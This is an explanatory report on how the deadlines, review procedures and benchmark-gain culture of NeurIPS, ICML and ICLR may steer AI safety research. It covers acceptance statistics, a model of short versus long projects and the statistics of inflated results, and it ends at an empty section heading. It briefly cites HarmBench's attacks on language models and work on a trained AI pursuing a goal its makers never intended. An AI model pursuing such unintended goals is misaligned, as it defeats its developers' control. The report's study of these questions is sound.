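# Conference deadlines, benchmark gains and the review of AI safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

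## The three conferences, safety papers and the claim to be tested

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) are the main publication venues of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data. Each meets once a year. Researchers who work on AI safety, which means understanding and preventing the harm that AI systems may do, submit papers to the same three venues, where they go through the same review as other papers. Critics say this distorts safety research because deadlines and reviewers who want better numbers draw people toward projects that can show a measurable improvement before the deadline, and away from conceptual work and reports that something does not work.

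In machine learning, as in much of computer science, a conference paper is itself the publication, full-length and peer-reviewed, with a permanent place in the proceedings. In most other sciences, researchers use conferences to discuss work that will later appear in a journal. The usual explanation for the difference is speed. A journal may take a year or more to handle a paper, and a method can go out of date in that time, while a conference decides on a date known in advance. Machine learning does have journals, which accept submissions at any time. NeurIPS (2026) has chosen 88 papers from three of them, most from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, for presentation at its December meeting. A single year's main track, which is for ordinary research papers, now has more than 5,000.

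NeurIPS dates from 1987 and describes its annual meeting as combining talks and posters on refereed papers with tutorials, workshops and a trade exposition. This year's meeting will be in Sydney, with satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). ICML, which is older, held its 43rd meeting in Seoul in July 2026. According to ICML (2026), the meeting had drawn 20,456 people in person by the opening day, compared with 2,429 in 2017, and general registration sold out for the first time. ICLR began in 2013 with a focus on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and is known for making submissions and reviews public while reviewing is still under way. The three conferences overlap so much in subject that researchers often submit a paper rejected by one to the next.

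### From submission to decision

Suppose a group has found a way to train a chatbot to refuse more requests for help with crimes, and wants to publish the method at NeurIPS 2026. The group first submits an abstract through OpenReview, the website on which all three conferences run their reviewing. The abstract fixes the list of authors and lets the organisers start finding reviewers. At this conference, the full paper is due two days later. The main-track handbook of NeurIPS (2026) allows nine pages of main text. Appendices can go beyond that limit, but reviewers need not read supplementary material. Review is double-blind, so the authors leave out their names and the reviewers stay anonymous too. The authors also choose a contribution type, a label introduced in 2026, such as "Theory" or "Negative Results", that guides how reviewers apply the criteria.

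Three or more reviewers, mostly other authors, then read the paper. ICML, for example, wants reviewers to have the research experience of a second-year graduate student and at least two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author, and aims to give each of them five or six submissions. On the NeurIPS form, reviewers summarise the paper, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and rate its quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4. They also give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and score their own confidence.

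From here on, the most important person is the area chair, a senior reviewer who weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. At NeurIPS, the area chair writes a first assessment before the authors respond, so that they know which objections could change the outcome. The authors may respond to each review in up to 10,000 characters. They can report new results but cannot upload a revised paper, and the decision is still based on the original submission. The reviewers, area chair and authors discuss the responses, and then the reviewers and area chair continue without the authors. The area chair settles the recommendation with a senior area chair, and the program chairs, who run the whole process, make the final decision. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set 24 September as the decision date, which makes the turnaround, the time from the full-paper deadline to the decision, about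 four and a half months.

Reviewers' scores alone do not decide whether a paper is accepted. In *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the NeurIPS program chairs describe accepting some papers because an area chair argued for them against the reviewers, and rejecting some highly rated ones because an area chair found a serious problem late. They also noticed reviewers who raised a score just to end an exchange with the authors, then fell silent or turned critical in the private discussion. Published scores therefore may not reflect what reviewers value.

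The final scores from ICLR 2026 give almost no information about what a good reply to reviewers can achieve, because the organisers reset all scores to their values before the authors' replies. According to ICLR, a user had exploited a flaw in OpenReview partway through the discussion and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large part of the submissions. Threats and attempts at collusion followed. Besides resetting the scores, the organisers stopped the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair, who had to guess how the exchange would have ended. ICLR found that the overall relation between reviews and acceptances was similar to earlier years.

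Researchers may submit a rejected paper to another conference, but not to two at once. ICML's full-paper deadline in 2026 fell after ICLR's decisions, so a group whose paper ICLR had rejected could submit it to ICML within days. The resubmission window is the time from one conference's decision to the next one's full-paper deadline.

### Submissions and acceptances

| Main track | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
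|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.52% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

These are the latest official figures for each conference, except the ICML percentage, which is calculated from its two counts. Adding up the submissions would overstate the number of distinct papers, because resubmitted papers would be counted more than once.

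The ICLR share is a share of all valid submissions. These include 5,042 papers that authors withdrew, presumably in many cases after seeing poor reviews, and 779 that the organisers rejected for breaches of procedure or content rules, without judging their merit. ICLR accepted 38.9% of the 13,763 papers that reached a final decision. (These three groups add up to 59 more than ICLR's stated total, too few to change the shares much.) The acceptance rate therefore depends a good deal on whether it is based on all valid submissions or only on papers that reached a final decision, and a comparison between kinds of paper has to use the same basis for both.

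Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, a third-party tally, lists 1,838 NeurIPS submissions in 2015. The 2025 figure is almost twelve times as large. The acceptance rate stayed between about 20% and 26% every year from 2015 to 2024. To handle the 2025 submissions, NeurIPS needed 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs, with about 13 papers for each area chair. Its program chairs concede that recruiting on this scale brings in less experienced people and makes decisions noisier. Results for an individual area chair's batch can differ greatly from the average. Mao, in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, describes handling 16 papers and recommending one.

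The organisers do not think all this volume is healthy. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe a rising concern about submissions that burden reviewers without advancing the field, particularly "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme. ICML now requires authors to cite and discuss their own related submissions, and anyone with four or more papers must help with reviewing. The complaint is about machine learning as a whole and does not show that the same thing has happened in safety research.

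### Benchmark gains and kinds of safety paper

The group with the chatbot will most likely use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to persuade a reviewer that its method works. Suppose the benchmark consists of 400 harmful requests and the score is the share that the chatbot refuses. The group also needs a baseline, an existing method to compare with. The chatbot refuses 320 requests (80%) when trained with the best earlier method and 348 (87%) when trained with the new one. This seven-point difference is a benchmark gain, a higher score than the baselines, presented as the paper's main result.

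The comparison is attractive because a reviewer with five other papers to read can understand it at a glance, and nobody has to agree first on what "harmful" means. But the seven-point difference would be the same even if the new chatbot answered the same requests when they were reworded, or had also started refusing innocent questions.

In this report, a safety paper is one whose stated aim is to understand, measure or reduce harm from AI systems, whether from misuse, error or a system pursuing something its makers never intended. The definition uses aim because effects are hard to know. People disagree about whether some work counts, such as research on fooling image classifiers, so any tally of safety papers will depend on who does the classifying.

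Some safety papers offer a method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, NeurIPS 2017) describes training a program by asking people which of two short clips of its behaviour they prefer, fitting a model to their choices, and training the program to score well by that model. Developers later adapted the technique to chatbots. Other papers offer an evaluation, a way of measuring how safe a system is. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, ICML 2024) tested 18 methods of attack on 33 language models and defences to see which could extract harmful answers. It also proposed a new defence and reported how well it held up, so one paper can offer both a method and an evaluation.

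A conceptual paper's main contribution is a definition, distinction, argument or problem statement. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues distinguished the goal that a training process selects for from the goal that the trained system might pursue, and explained how the two could differ. They ran no experiments, and they posted the paper online instead of publishing it at one of the three conferences. Conceptual papers are easy to confuse with position papers, which argue for a view about what the field should do or believe. NeurIPS and ICML take position papers in a separate track, so acceptance there is little evidence of how a new definition would fare in the main track.

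The remaining kind is the negative result, a finding that a method, claim or expected effect fails, or that a goal cannot be reached. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that ICLR had just accepted against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier go wrong. Seven of the nine seemed strong because of the same flaw, and they broke six of those completely and one in part. Their paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, won a best-paper award at ICML. Since the conferences do accept some negative results, the serious version of the complaint is about how likely acceptance is and how researchers respond to those odds.

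### The argument in six steps

Set out as an argument, the complaint runs like this:

1. The conference calendar favours projects that finish within months.
2. For such a project a benchmark gain is the surest result to have ready by the deadline, although it is weak evidence about safety.
3. Reviewers reward benchmark gains.
4. Reviewers mark down conceptual papers and negative results.
5. Safety researchers need acceptances at these conferences.
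6. So some safety researchers sincerely work on an easier question than the one they set out to answer.

The word "sincerely" matters because it limits the conclusion to researchers who have stopped seeing a difference between "does this chatbot refuse the 400 requests?" and "is this chatbot safe to release?". It excludes a researcher who thinks a benchmark worthless but knowingly submits to it anyway for the sake of a career. Answering an easier question while believing that it is the intended one is called problem substitution. It is harder to detect than cynicism because the researcher will deny it in good faith.

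The best evidence against the idea that the conference calendar shortens projects would be that long projects appear at these conferences as often as short ones. Frequent deadlines could also reduce the pressure to finish quickly, since a group that misses one has another within months. If researchers who write for journals, which take submissions at any time, choose the same sort of project, the deadlines are probably not the cause.

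Pursuing a benchmark gain may be riskier than it looks. Rivals can publish a higher score a week before the deadline, or the improvement can vanish when someone repeats the run. If these projects fail about as often as others, it is wrong to call them the "surest". And if benchmark scores turned out to predict how systems behave once people use them, the criticism that they are weak evidence would be wrong, and most of the reason to worry would disappear.

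The claim that reviewers reward benchmark gains is a causal one. Papers with large gains may do well in review because careful groups produce both large gains and good papers. To count against the claim, a study would have to control for the quality of the work and find that a higher benchmark score did not help a paper in review.

The claim about conceptual papers and negative results would be wrong if they were accepted at the same rate as other papers of similar merit. This is difficult to check because NeurIPS publishes a rejected paper's reviews only if its authors ask. For 2025, Paper Copilot could list only 251 rejected papers, although more than 16,000 submissions were not accepted. Rewarding one kind of paper also does not necessarily penalise another, though it would if the number of places were fixed. The 2025 program chairs maintain that places were not the limit and that they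 accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold. But the acceptance rate has stayed near a quarter while submissions have multiplied, which looks a lot like the effect of a quota, even if nobody set one.

How much safety researchers depend on the conferences is partly determined by who employs them and who reads their work. If they get hired and funded on the strength of company reports, blog posts or journal articles, the preferences of ICML reviewers will not affect the field's direction much.

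The conclusion could be false even if all five premises are true. Researchers may take up an easier question as a first step and say so in the paper, which is ordinary science. They may also have preferred measurable questions before they submitted anything, in which case the conferences attract people with that preference but don't create it. The strongest evidence for the critics would be a record of researchers switching to a different question because of what they could finish and get past reviewers, while still describing the result as an answer to the original question.

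## The yearly calendar and the projects that fit it

The critics' argument starts from the yearly calendar, which has full-paper deadlines in late January, early May and late September. The conferences' own pages sometimes give different dates for the same deadline.

### Deadlines, decisions and the gaps between them

| Conference | Full-paper deadline | Decision | Turnaround | Days since previous deadline |
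|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 24 September 2025 | 22 or 25 January 2026 | 120 or 123 days | – |
| ICML 2026 | 28 January 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 92 days | 126 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 141 days | 98 |
| ICLR 2027 | 25 September 2026 | 16 December 2026 (planned) | 82 days | 142 |
| ICML 2027 | 22 January 2027 | 3 May 2027 (planned) | 101 days | 119 |

ICLR's list of meeting dates puts the ICLR 2026 decisions on 22 January, but its *Call for Papers* puts them on 25 January. ICML's list of dates for 2026 has no decision date. The 30 April date in the table comes from a third-party listing, AI Scholar's *ICML 2026*, and matches the day the Japanese company LY Corporation posted its notice *4 papers accepted at ICML 2026* (2026).

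An early version of ICLR's author guidelines for 2027 listed a full-paper deadline of 16 September and decisions on 9 December. By the end of July, ICLR's home page listed 25 September and 16 December instead, and its call for papers still had those dates in September. The change matters to anyone waiting to hear from NeurIPS, because the 16 September deadline would have fallen eight days before NeurIPS decisions.

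A NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR deadline falls every four months on average. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the gaps between deadlines were 126, 98 and 142 days, an average of 122. A group that starts a new project the day after the ICML deadline has 14 weeks until the NeurIPS deadline, while a group that starts after the NeurIPS deadline has 20 weeks until the ICLR deadline. Turnarounds vary more than these gaps, from under three months to nearly five.

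Researchers who also publish in computer vision or language processing face more deadlines than those of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning* (2020), Yoshua Bengio estimated that his group had a deadline roughly every two months. Bengio is a Turing Award winner who was then on the NeurIPS advisory board and the ICLR board.

### A rejected paper's year

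The resubmission window starts with the decision, but authors see their reviews weeks earlier and can often guess the outcome. Those who start revising then have more time than those who wait for the decision.

| Rejected by | Next deadline | Days from reviews | Days from decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | ICML 2026 | 78 | 3 or 6 |
| ICML 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 | 43 | 6 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | ICLR 2027 | about 64 | 1 |
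| ICLR 2027 | ICML 2027 | 78 | 37 |

A group can rewrite an introduction or add a missing comparison in six days, and change the formatting in one. Only the 37 days between ICLR 2027 and ICML 2027 leave room for a substantial new experiment after a rejection. A group that expects a rejection can withdraw as soon as it has read the reviews, to have more time before the next deadline. At ICLR, however, a withdrawn paper stays public and immediately shows the authors' names.

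All three conferences ban double submission, but their rules are not equally clear about the days when two conferences' calendars overlap. ICML requires that a paper no longer be under submission to any other conference by ICML's full-paper deadline, so a group can register an abstract at ICML while it waits for ICLR's decision.

It is less clear whether a paper rejected by NeurIPS could go straight to ICLR. ICLR required abstracts by 18 September, six days before NeurIPS announced its decisions, and it deletes placeholder abstracts. NeurIPS bans authors from submitting the same work to another archival venue while it is under review, but its rule does not specify whether an abstract alone counts as a submission. If an abstract does not count, a group could have filed a genuine one on 18 September, learned of the NeurIPS rejection on the 24th and uploaded the paper to ICLR on the 25th. Otherwise,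 the group would have had to withdraw from NeurIPS before hearing the result, or wait 120 days for ICML.

Suppose the group with the chatbot had finished a year earlier and sent its paper to ICLR on 24 September 2025. ICLR rejects it in late January, and the group submits it to ICML on 28 January. ICML rejects it on 30 April. The group registers an abstract with NeurIPS by 4 May and uploads the paper by 6 May. NeurIPS decides on 24 September 2026, a year after the first deadline. The paper has been under review for all but about two weeks of that year.

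If each conference accepts a quarter of papers and the decisions are independent, a paper submitted to ICLR, then ICML, then NeurIPS until one accepts it has a 58% chance of acceptance (1 − 0.75³). Out of 100 such papers, ICLR accepts 25, ICML about 19 and NeurIPS about 14, and all three reject the other 42.

Assuming that each try is independent overstates the chance of acceptance, because a weak paper is still weak at the next conference. Suppose instead that half of the papers have a 45% chance at every conference and the other half have a 5% chance. The average on the first try is still 25%, but only 49% of the papers get in within three tries. Revision between tries would raise that figure.

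Bengio describes resubmission as drawing a new sample of reviewers until a paper is accepted, which places a large burden on reviewers. ICML has a related concern that when scores are noisy, authors may submit more borderline papers in the hope of getting lucky. Both complaints also apply to longer projects, since a paper that took a year can be resubmitted to one conference after another too.

### Two projects and one student

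The example of a doctoral student who can work on only one project at a time shows why short projects might win anyway. Project A is a new way of training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, which the student will test on an existing benchmark. It takes four months and is ready by the deadline with probability 0.9, so the student can do three such projects a year. Project B is to define what counts as a chatbot deceiving its user and build a test from that definition. It takes a year and produces a paper with probability 0.75. These numbers are illustrative. Reviewers accept a quarter of papers of either kind, and for now each paper can be submitted only once.

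The expected number of accepted papers per year is the number of projects, times the chance that each is ready, times the chance of acceptance:

- Project A: 3 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.675
- Project B: 1 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875

The first figure is 3.6 times the second, so a student who wants to get the most out of a year should choose B only if a B paper is worth at least 3.6 times as much as an A paper. "Worth" could mean value to a future employer or value to AI safety, and these may differ greatly. Employers do sometimes count papers. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, a 2016 article on research incentives, notes that people often treat the number of papers as a sign of quality, particularly for young researchers whose work has had little time to gather citations.

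The result depends on the assumptions as follows:

| Assumption changed | A, papers a year | B, papers a year | How much more a B paper must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.19 | 3.6 times |
| Reviewers accept half of B papers | 0.68 | 0.38 | 1.8 times |
| Reviewers accept 15% of B papers | 0.68 | 0.11 | 6 times |
| A is ready with probability 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 2.4 times |
| B also gives an interim paper with probability 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 2.2 times |
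| Every paper gets three independent tries | 1.56 | 0.43 | 3.6 times |

More lenient reviewing could not easily make the two projects equal, because reviewers would have to accept 90% of B papers. Resubmission helps both projects by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio between them. An interim paper helps B a good deal, which gives the student a reason to look for a part of the long project that can be published on its own.

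Averages also don't show the risk of having no paper accepted. If each paper is submitted only once, the student has a 53% chance of at least one acceptance in a year of A projects and a 19% chance in a year of B projects. Over a four-year doctorate, the chances are 95% and 56%. Someone who needs one paper to get a job might choose A for that reason alone, even if they believe B papers are ten times as valuable.

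The calculation so far doesn't depend on the conference calendar. If the student sent papers to a journal that accepts submissions on any day, A would still produce three times as many attempts. If there were one conference a year, the student could submit three A papers to it at once. The factor of 3.6 comes from counting papers when one kind takes a third as long to write as the other. Critics who attribute it to the deadlines are wrong, or at least need a further argument.

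Conference deadlines can give a group a reason to cut the last few weeks of a project. Suppose a group starts work on 28 January and needs 110 days. It would finish on 18 May, 12 days too late for NeurIPS, and would have to wait until 25 September to submit to ICLR. If the group drops the last 12 days of work (perhaps a check on whether the chatbot still refuses when someone rewords the requests), it makes the NeurIPS deadline and gets a decision on 24 September instead of 16 December, 83 days sooner. At a journal with no deadline and a constant turnaround, the same cut would bring the decision forward by only 12 days, about a seventh as much.

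This incentive also applies to long projects, since a group in its twelfth month of work still has a deadline to meet. It is therefore a better reason to expect hurried checking than to expect short projects. But the deadline may also affect the choice of project, because a student who knows the date is fixed may pick a question they are sure to answer by then.

### What haste does to research

The most careful evidence that haste lowers quality comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive because it has objective measures of each structure's quality, such as its resolution and how well it fits the experimental data, and because it shows when several teams were working on the same protein. Clancy explains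 in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* that this overlap is visible because scientists report when they take a sample to a synchrotron, a source of intense X-rays.

Hill and Stein model scientists who choose how long to let a project mature. More time makes the work better but raises the risk that a rival will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so in the model scientists rush those projects the most. The data fit this result, as protein structures that looked more promising beforehand drew more competition, took less time and were of lower quality.

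The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first. Promising proteins might be harder to work on, which would also make the results worse, but difficulty alone would not explain that difference. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures would have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

These scientists were racing each other and had no common submission date, so the study is strong evidence that time pressure lowers quality but only indirect evidence about conference deadlines. Machine learning researchers race each other too. Bengio describes students hurrying to publish for fear that someone elsewhere has the same idea. NeurIPS reduces this pressure somewhat with a rule on contemporaneous work. For the 2026 conference, reviewers should generally not reject a paper because of a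 comparison with one that appeared online after 1 March. Authors must still cite such work and, where feasible, compare their results with it.

Losing a race also does less harm than the rush to publish might suggest, because the slower team keeps most of the credit. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a protein structure were less likely to publish in top journals and received 21% fewer citations. In a 2023 draft of the same study, they estimated that being beaten reduced a team's chance of publishing at all by only 2.6%.

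The most direct evidence from machine learning is Bengio's testimony. Students sometimes came to him two months before a deadline and asked for an idea they could carry out in that time. This is what the critics have in mind, because the student has accepted the deadline before having a research question. Bengio also thought that the rush left too little time to check results, and that some of the most important advances had come from slower work. He was well placed to see this, but he gives no frequency more precise than "sometimes", and a supervisor is likely to remember students who asked for a quick idea better than those who brought a longer project.

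The evidence that the calendar affects when people work is firmer. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, describes an "aggressive tempo of deadline after deadline" that keeps groups running experiments continuously. Some groups that share computers agree to give priority to whichever research area has the next deadline. Researchers see shared facilities with ordinary queues as unreliable because a job that waits a week may finish after the conference deadline. Many conceptual projects need very little computing and would avoid this particular pressure.

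The complaint predates the present boom. *A Revised Publication Model for ECML PKDD* (2012), a proposal for reforming a European machine learning conference, summarises a 2010 critique by Jonathan Grudin, a former journal editor. Grudin blamed computer science's reliance on conferences for "deadline-driven short-term research" and thought high rejection rates favoured cautious, incremental results. *Journals for Certification, Conferences for Rapid Dissemination* (2011) argues that deadlines and page limits make serious revision difficult, even in journal issues of conference papers. Both arguments are based on experience and lack a comparison group.

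Reviewers might be expected to accept fewer last-minute papers if haste badly damaged them. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) examined about 28,000 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. Papers submitted at least a week early had an acceptance rate of 44.0%, compared with about 43% for last-minute papers and 38.9% overall. The paper emphasizes the gap between early papers and the overall average, but last-minute papers beat the average by nearly as much. The one-point difference between early and last-minute papers is small, and the study doesn't show that timing caused it. Reviewers did disagree more about the last-minute papers. Upload time is also a poor measure of haste, since a careful group may finish weeks before the deadline and still upload on the final evening.

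*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), which revisits an experiment at the 2014 NeurIPS conference, found that reviews submitted after the reviewing deadline gave higher quality scores on average. The difference was statistically significant, but the reason is unclear. Tired reviewers may be more lenient, or the organisers may have found different people to write the late reviews.

Astronomers mostly write for journals, but they also face deadlines. *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) draws on interviews in which astronomers described this pressure. Committees that allocate telescope time look at applicants' publications, so researchers try to get papers out before applications close. The study argues that researchers eventually can no longer tell these man-made deadlines from limits set by the science itself. The interviewees feared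 that the pressure inhibits deep and risky projects. If machine learning gave up conference deadlines, its researchers might well work to the dates of grant and job applications instead.

None of these works compares how long projects last in similar fields with and without conference deadlines, which would be a proper test of the critics' first premise. There is good evidence of hurried work, but the evidence that deadlines make people choose shorter projects is mostly Bengio's anecdote and the reasoning behind the model.

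### What deadlines are good for

A group with a year-long project can skip two of the three yearly deadlines and lose only the shorter papers it might have written in the meantime. That loss may matter a lot to a student who needs publications, but very little to a tenured professor or a well-funded company team.

Frequent deadlines also put less pressure on researchers to rush than rare ones do. The group that was going to finish 12 days late for NeurIPS had to wait 130 days after finishing for the next deadline. If NeurIPS were the only conference, the group would have had to wait almost a year and would have been much more tempted to skip the last check. Any proposal to slow the field down by abolishing two of the three deadlines would have to account for this added pressure.

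ICLR lets authors upload revised versions after the deadline, during the public discussion. For ICLR 2027, that discussion ends on 18 November, almost eight weeks after the deadline. A group can finish a missing experiment in that time, but reviewers may ignore changes that go far beyond the original paper.

Preprints further weaken the case against deadlines. All three conferences let a group post its paper online as soon as it is ready, without waiting for peer review, so the group can show that it was first and start hearing from readers. Bengio agrees that preprints now spread ideas faster than conferences do, but he draws the opposite conclusion: because conferences are no longer needed for speed, they could highlight work that is one or two years old. A preprint doesn't count as an acceptance, so it relieves the pressure to be first more than the pressure to have something on a CV.

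The best argument for deadlines is that they force researchers to make vague projects concrete. A group might spend months discussing whether chatbots are honest. Once it has a paper due in May, it has to decide which statements count as lies, which chatbots to examine and what result would prove it wrong. Writing nine pages for strangers also exposes gaps that the group missed in conversation. Even if the conference rejects the paper, the group gets several reviews.

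Without a deadline, a project of this kind can drift for years. Suppose that project B would produce a paper with probability 0.5 without a deadline and 0.75 if the group aimed for a conference. A B paper would then have to be worth 3.6 times as much as an A paper, instead of 5.4 times. The deadline would make the long project more attractive, though the group may also be tempted to settle for the version of its question that is easiest to make concrete by May.

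### Slow science, submission caps and coding tools

The organisers of ICLR 2027 seem to share some of the critics' worry. In their call for papers, they tell experienced authors that "what we want most is your slow science", along with their most complete and exciting work. They ask these authors not to submit the same kind of project as five years ago, which the organisers suspect now takes half the time. They tell first-time authors that a typical ICLR paper takes significantly more work than a course project or anything a current AI agent can produce on its own. They advise anyone unsure whether a paper is ready to keep working and come back next year.

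ICLR has also limited each author to 20 papers, only one of which may lack an eligible reviewer among its authors. An eligible reviewer is someone who has published at a listed major conference or journal, so in practice a team of newcomers can submit only one paper. If authors are still over a limit at the full-paper deadline, ICLR rejects their excess submissions at random.

In a post explaining the policy, the organisers report that about 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no reciprocal reviewer among their authors. They rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. A quarter of 20% would be roughly 980 papers, but ICLR reported only 779 such rejections for the whole conference, so the two counts presumably have different bases. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the limit of 20 papers in 2026,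 and none had more than 20 accepted. The organisers concede that 20 is far more than a reasonable number, but they feared a stricter limit at short notice would hurt junior members of large groups.

These caps limit the number of submissions but do little to change the choice between projects A and B. The student in the model submits one paper to each conference, so the caps would not affect that student. They could discourage a laboratory from sending 30 small papers, or a newcomer from sending three. They also have drawbacks, which ICLR acknowledges. Junior researchers with several good papers left over from earlier rejections may count as newcomers, and so may established researchers who publish in other disciplines. The latter could include philosophers and social scientists who write about AI safety. The rule also gives newcomers a reason to offer an experienced researcher unearned authorship.

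ICML has relied more on punishment. Agarwal and colleagues think that generative AI tools have worsened the practice of splitting one project into several thin papers. They warn that ICML may reject every submission by anyone listed on an offending paper, including group leaders who did not know about the offence.

AI coding tools could change the choice between projects more than any of these rules. If they halve the time for every kind of work, the student can complete six A projects or two B projects a year, and a B paper must still be worth 3.6 times as much as an A paper. But the tools should help most with projects that consist mostly of coding and running experiments. Suppose such work takes up all four months of A but only four of B's twelve months, and the tools halve it. A then takes two months and B takes ten. At the same chances of success, A yields 1.35 accepted papers a year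 and B yields 0.225, so a B paper must be worth 6 times as much as an A paper.

ICLR's organisers hope authors will use the time differently. An experimental project that used to take eight months might now fit between two deadlines, final checks included. A student could spend the saved months on that larger experiment or a second small one.

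## What a benchmark gain shows and the criticism of chasing the state of the art

A student with four months until the next deadline will often aim for a benchmark gain. The gain can come from a better method, more tuning, more computing power or luck, and the numbers in a results table look the same in each case. Readers tend to take it to mean that the new method is better than the old one.

The group whose chatbot refused 348 of 400 harmful requests, compared with 320 for the best earlier method, may have found a better training method. Or it may have spent weeks tuning its own method's hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the size of each learning step) and run the earlier method only once, with its published settings. With equal tuning, the earlier method might have reached 348 refusals too.

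Luck can affect the scores in two ways. Training involves random choices that depend on a starting number called the seed, so the same method produces slightly different chatbots with different seeds. The 400 requests are also only a sample of the harmful things people might ask. If a chatbot would refuse 80% of all such requests, its score on a random 400 has a standard deviation of two points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02). Treating the two chatbots' scores as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 12 points for the difference, so the choice of requests probably doesn't explain the whole gain. It could easily explain a gain of one point, or four requests.

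### The best of ten variants

Suppose the benchmark has 1,600 requests, which lowers the standard deviation to one point. The group trains ten variants of its method, all exactly as good as the baseline, and each score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. Each variant's score is right on average, but the group reports the highest, and the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Because of this effect, known as the winner's curse, the paper reports, on average, a gain of 1.54 points for a method that is no better than the baseline.

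The group will also nearly always have a gain to report. If the baseline also has one noisy score, then it and the 10 variants are 11 equally good systems, each equally likely to come first, so the best variant beats the baseline 10 times out of 11. The critics' second premise, that a benchmark gain is the surest result to have ready by a deadline, is more plausible because a group that doesn't check its results will usually have a gain even when its idea has failed.

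The false gain grows with the number of variants and shrinks with repeated runs:

| Variants tried | Average false gain, one run each | Average false gain, mean of four runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 points | 0.42 points |
| 10 | 1.54 points | 0.77 points |
| 30 | 2.04 points | 1.02 points |
| 100 | 2.51 points | 1.25 points |

Averaging four runs halves the noise, because the standard deviation of a mean falls with the square root of the number of runs. But it also requires 40 training runs instead of ten, which a group with two weeks left may not be able to finish.

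A held-out test takes less compute than retraining with new seeds. The group picks its best variant on one set of requests, then scores that variant once on requests it has never used. If the variant led only because the first set was easy for it, the lead disappears, and the average false gain is zero. The test can't detect a lucky seed, because the winning chatbot may really be better than the other variants and keep scoring well on new requests. Another researcher who trains a chatbot by the same method won't get the same benefit, and only retraining with new seeds can reveal that.

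The group could also try ten settings for the earlier method and report the best one. On average, both scores are then 1.54 points too high and the difference between them is zero. Chance can still favour either method, and the new one will lead by more than a point roughly one time in ten. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, includes equal tuning in its minimum standard for a reproducible paper, along with stating the number of runs and the seeds.

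A high benchmark score can fall sharply when the experiment is repeated. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) tested ways for a detector of faked medical images to learn from its own errors. The configuration with the highest score in the study, 87.0, scored 76.5 and 74.5 in two repeat runs. Its average of 79.3 was not statistically different from that of a control that did no learning. Another configuration scored 86.5 and 81.5, averaging 4.5 points above the control. Choosing by the best single score would therefore have selected the wrong configuration, though two runs are also weak evidence for the other one.

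*Phantom Gains* (2026) audits methods by which language models learn from their own answers. One method, STaR, raised accuracy by 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 percentage points with three different seeds. Another, based on majority voting, raised it by 4.0 points with the first seed but lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with the other two, so a test using only the first seed would have shown an improvement from both methods.

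The ten-variant example is a pessimistic case because it assumes that the variants are equal in quality and that their noise is independent. If all ten answer the same requests, a hard set lowers every score together, and only the remaining noise can affect which variant scores highest. With a correlation of 0.75 between the variants' noise, the false gain falls from 1.54 points to 0.77.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five small benchmarks to compare two ways of choosing among 30 hyperparameter settings. One used separate validation data, as textbooks require, and the other used the test data. Choosing on the test data inflated scores on every benchmark. But in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in their main analysis, the average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated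 runs.

One reason is that some settings were clearly better than others and scored highest on either set of data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the two procedures ended with the same test accuracy in 48% of runs, nearly always because they had picked the same settings. On a much smaller benchmark, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, they ended with the same accuracy in only 13% of runs. Picking the best score is therefore most misleading when the test is small and the candidates differ little.

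### Tuning, choice of tasks and the pursuit of records

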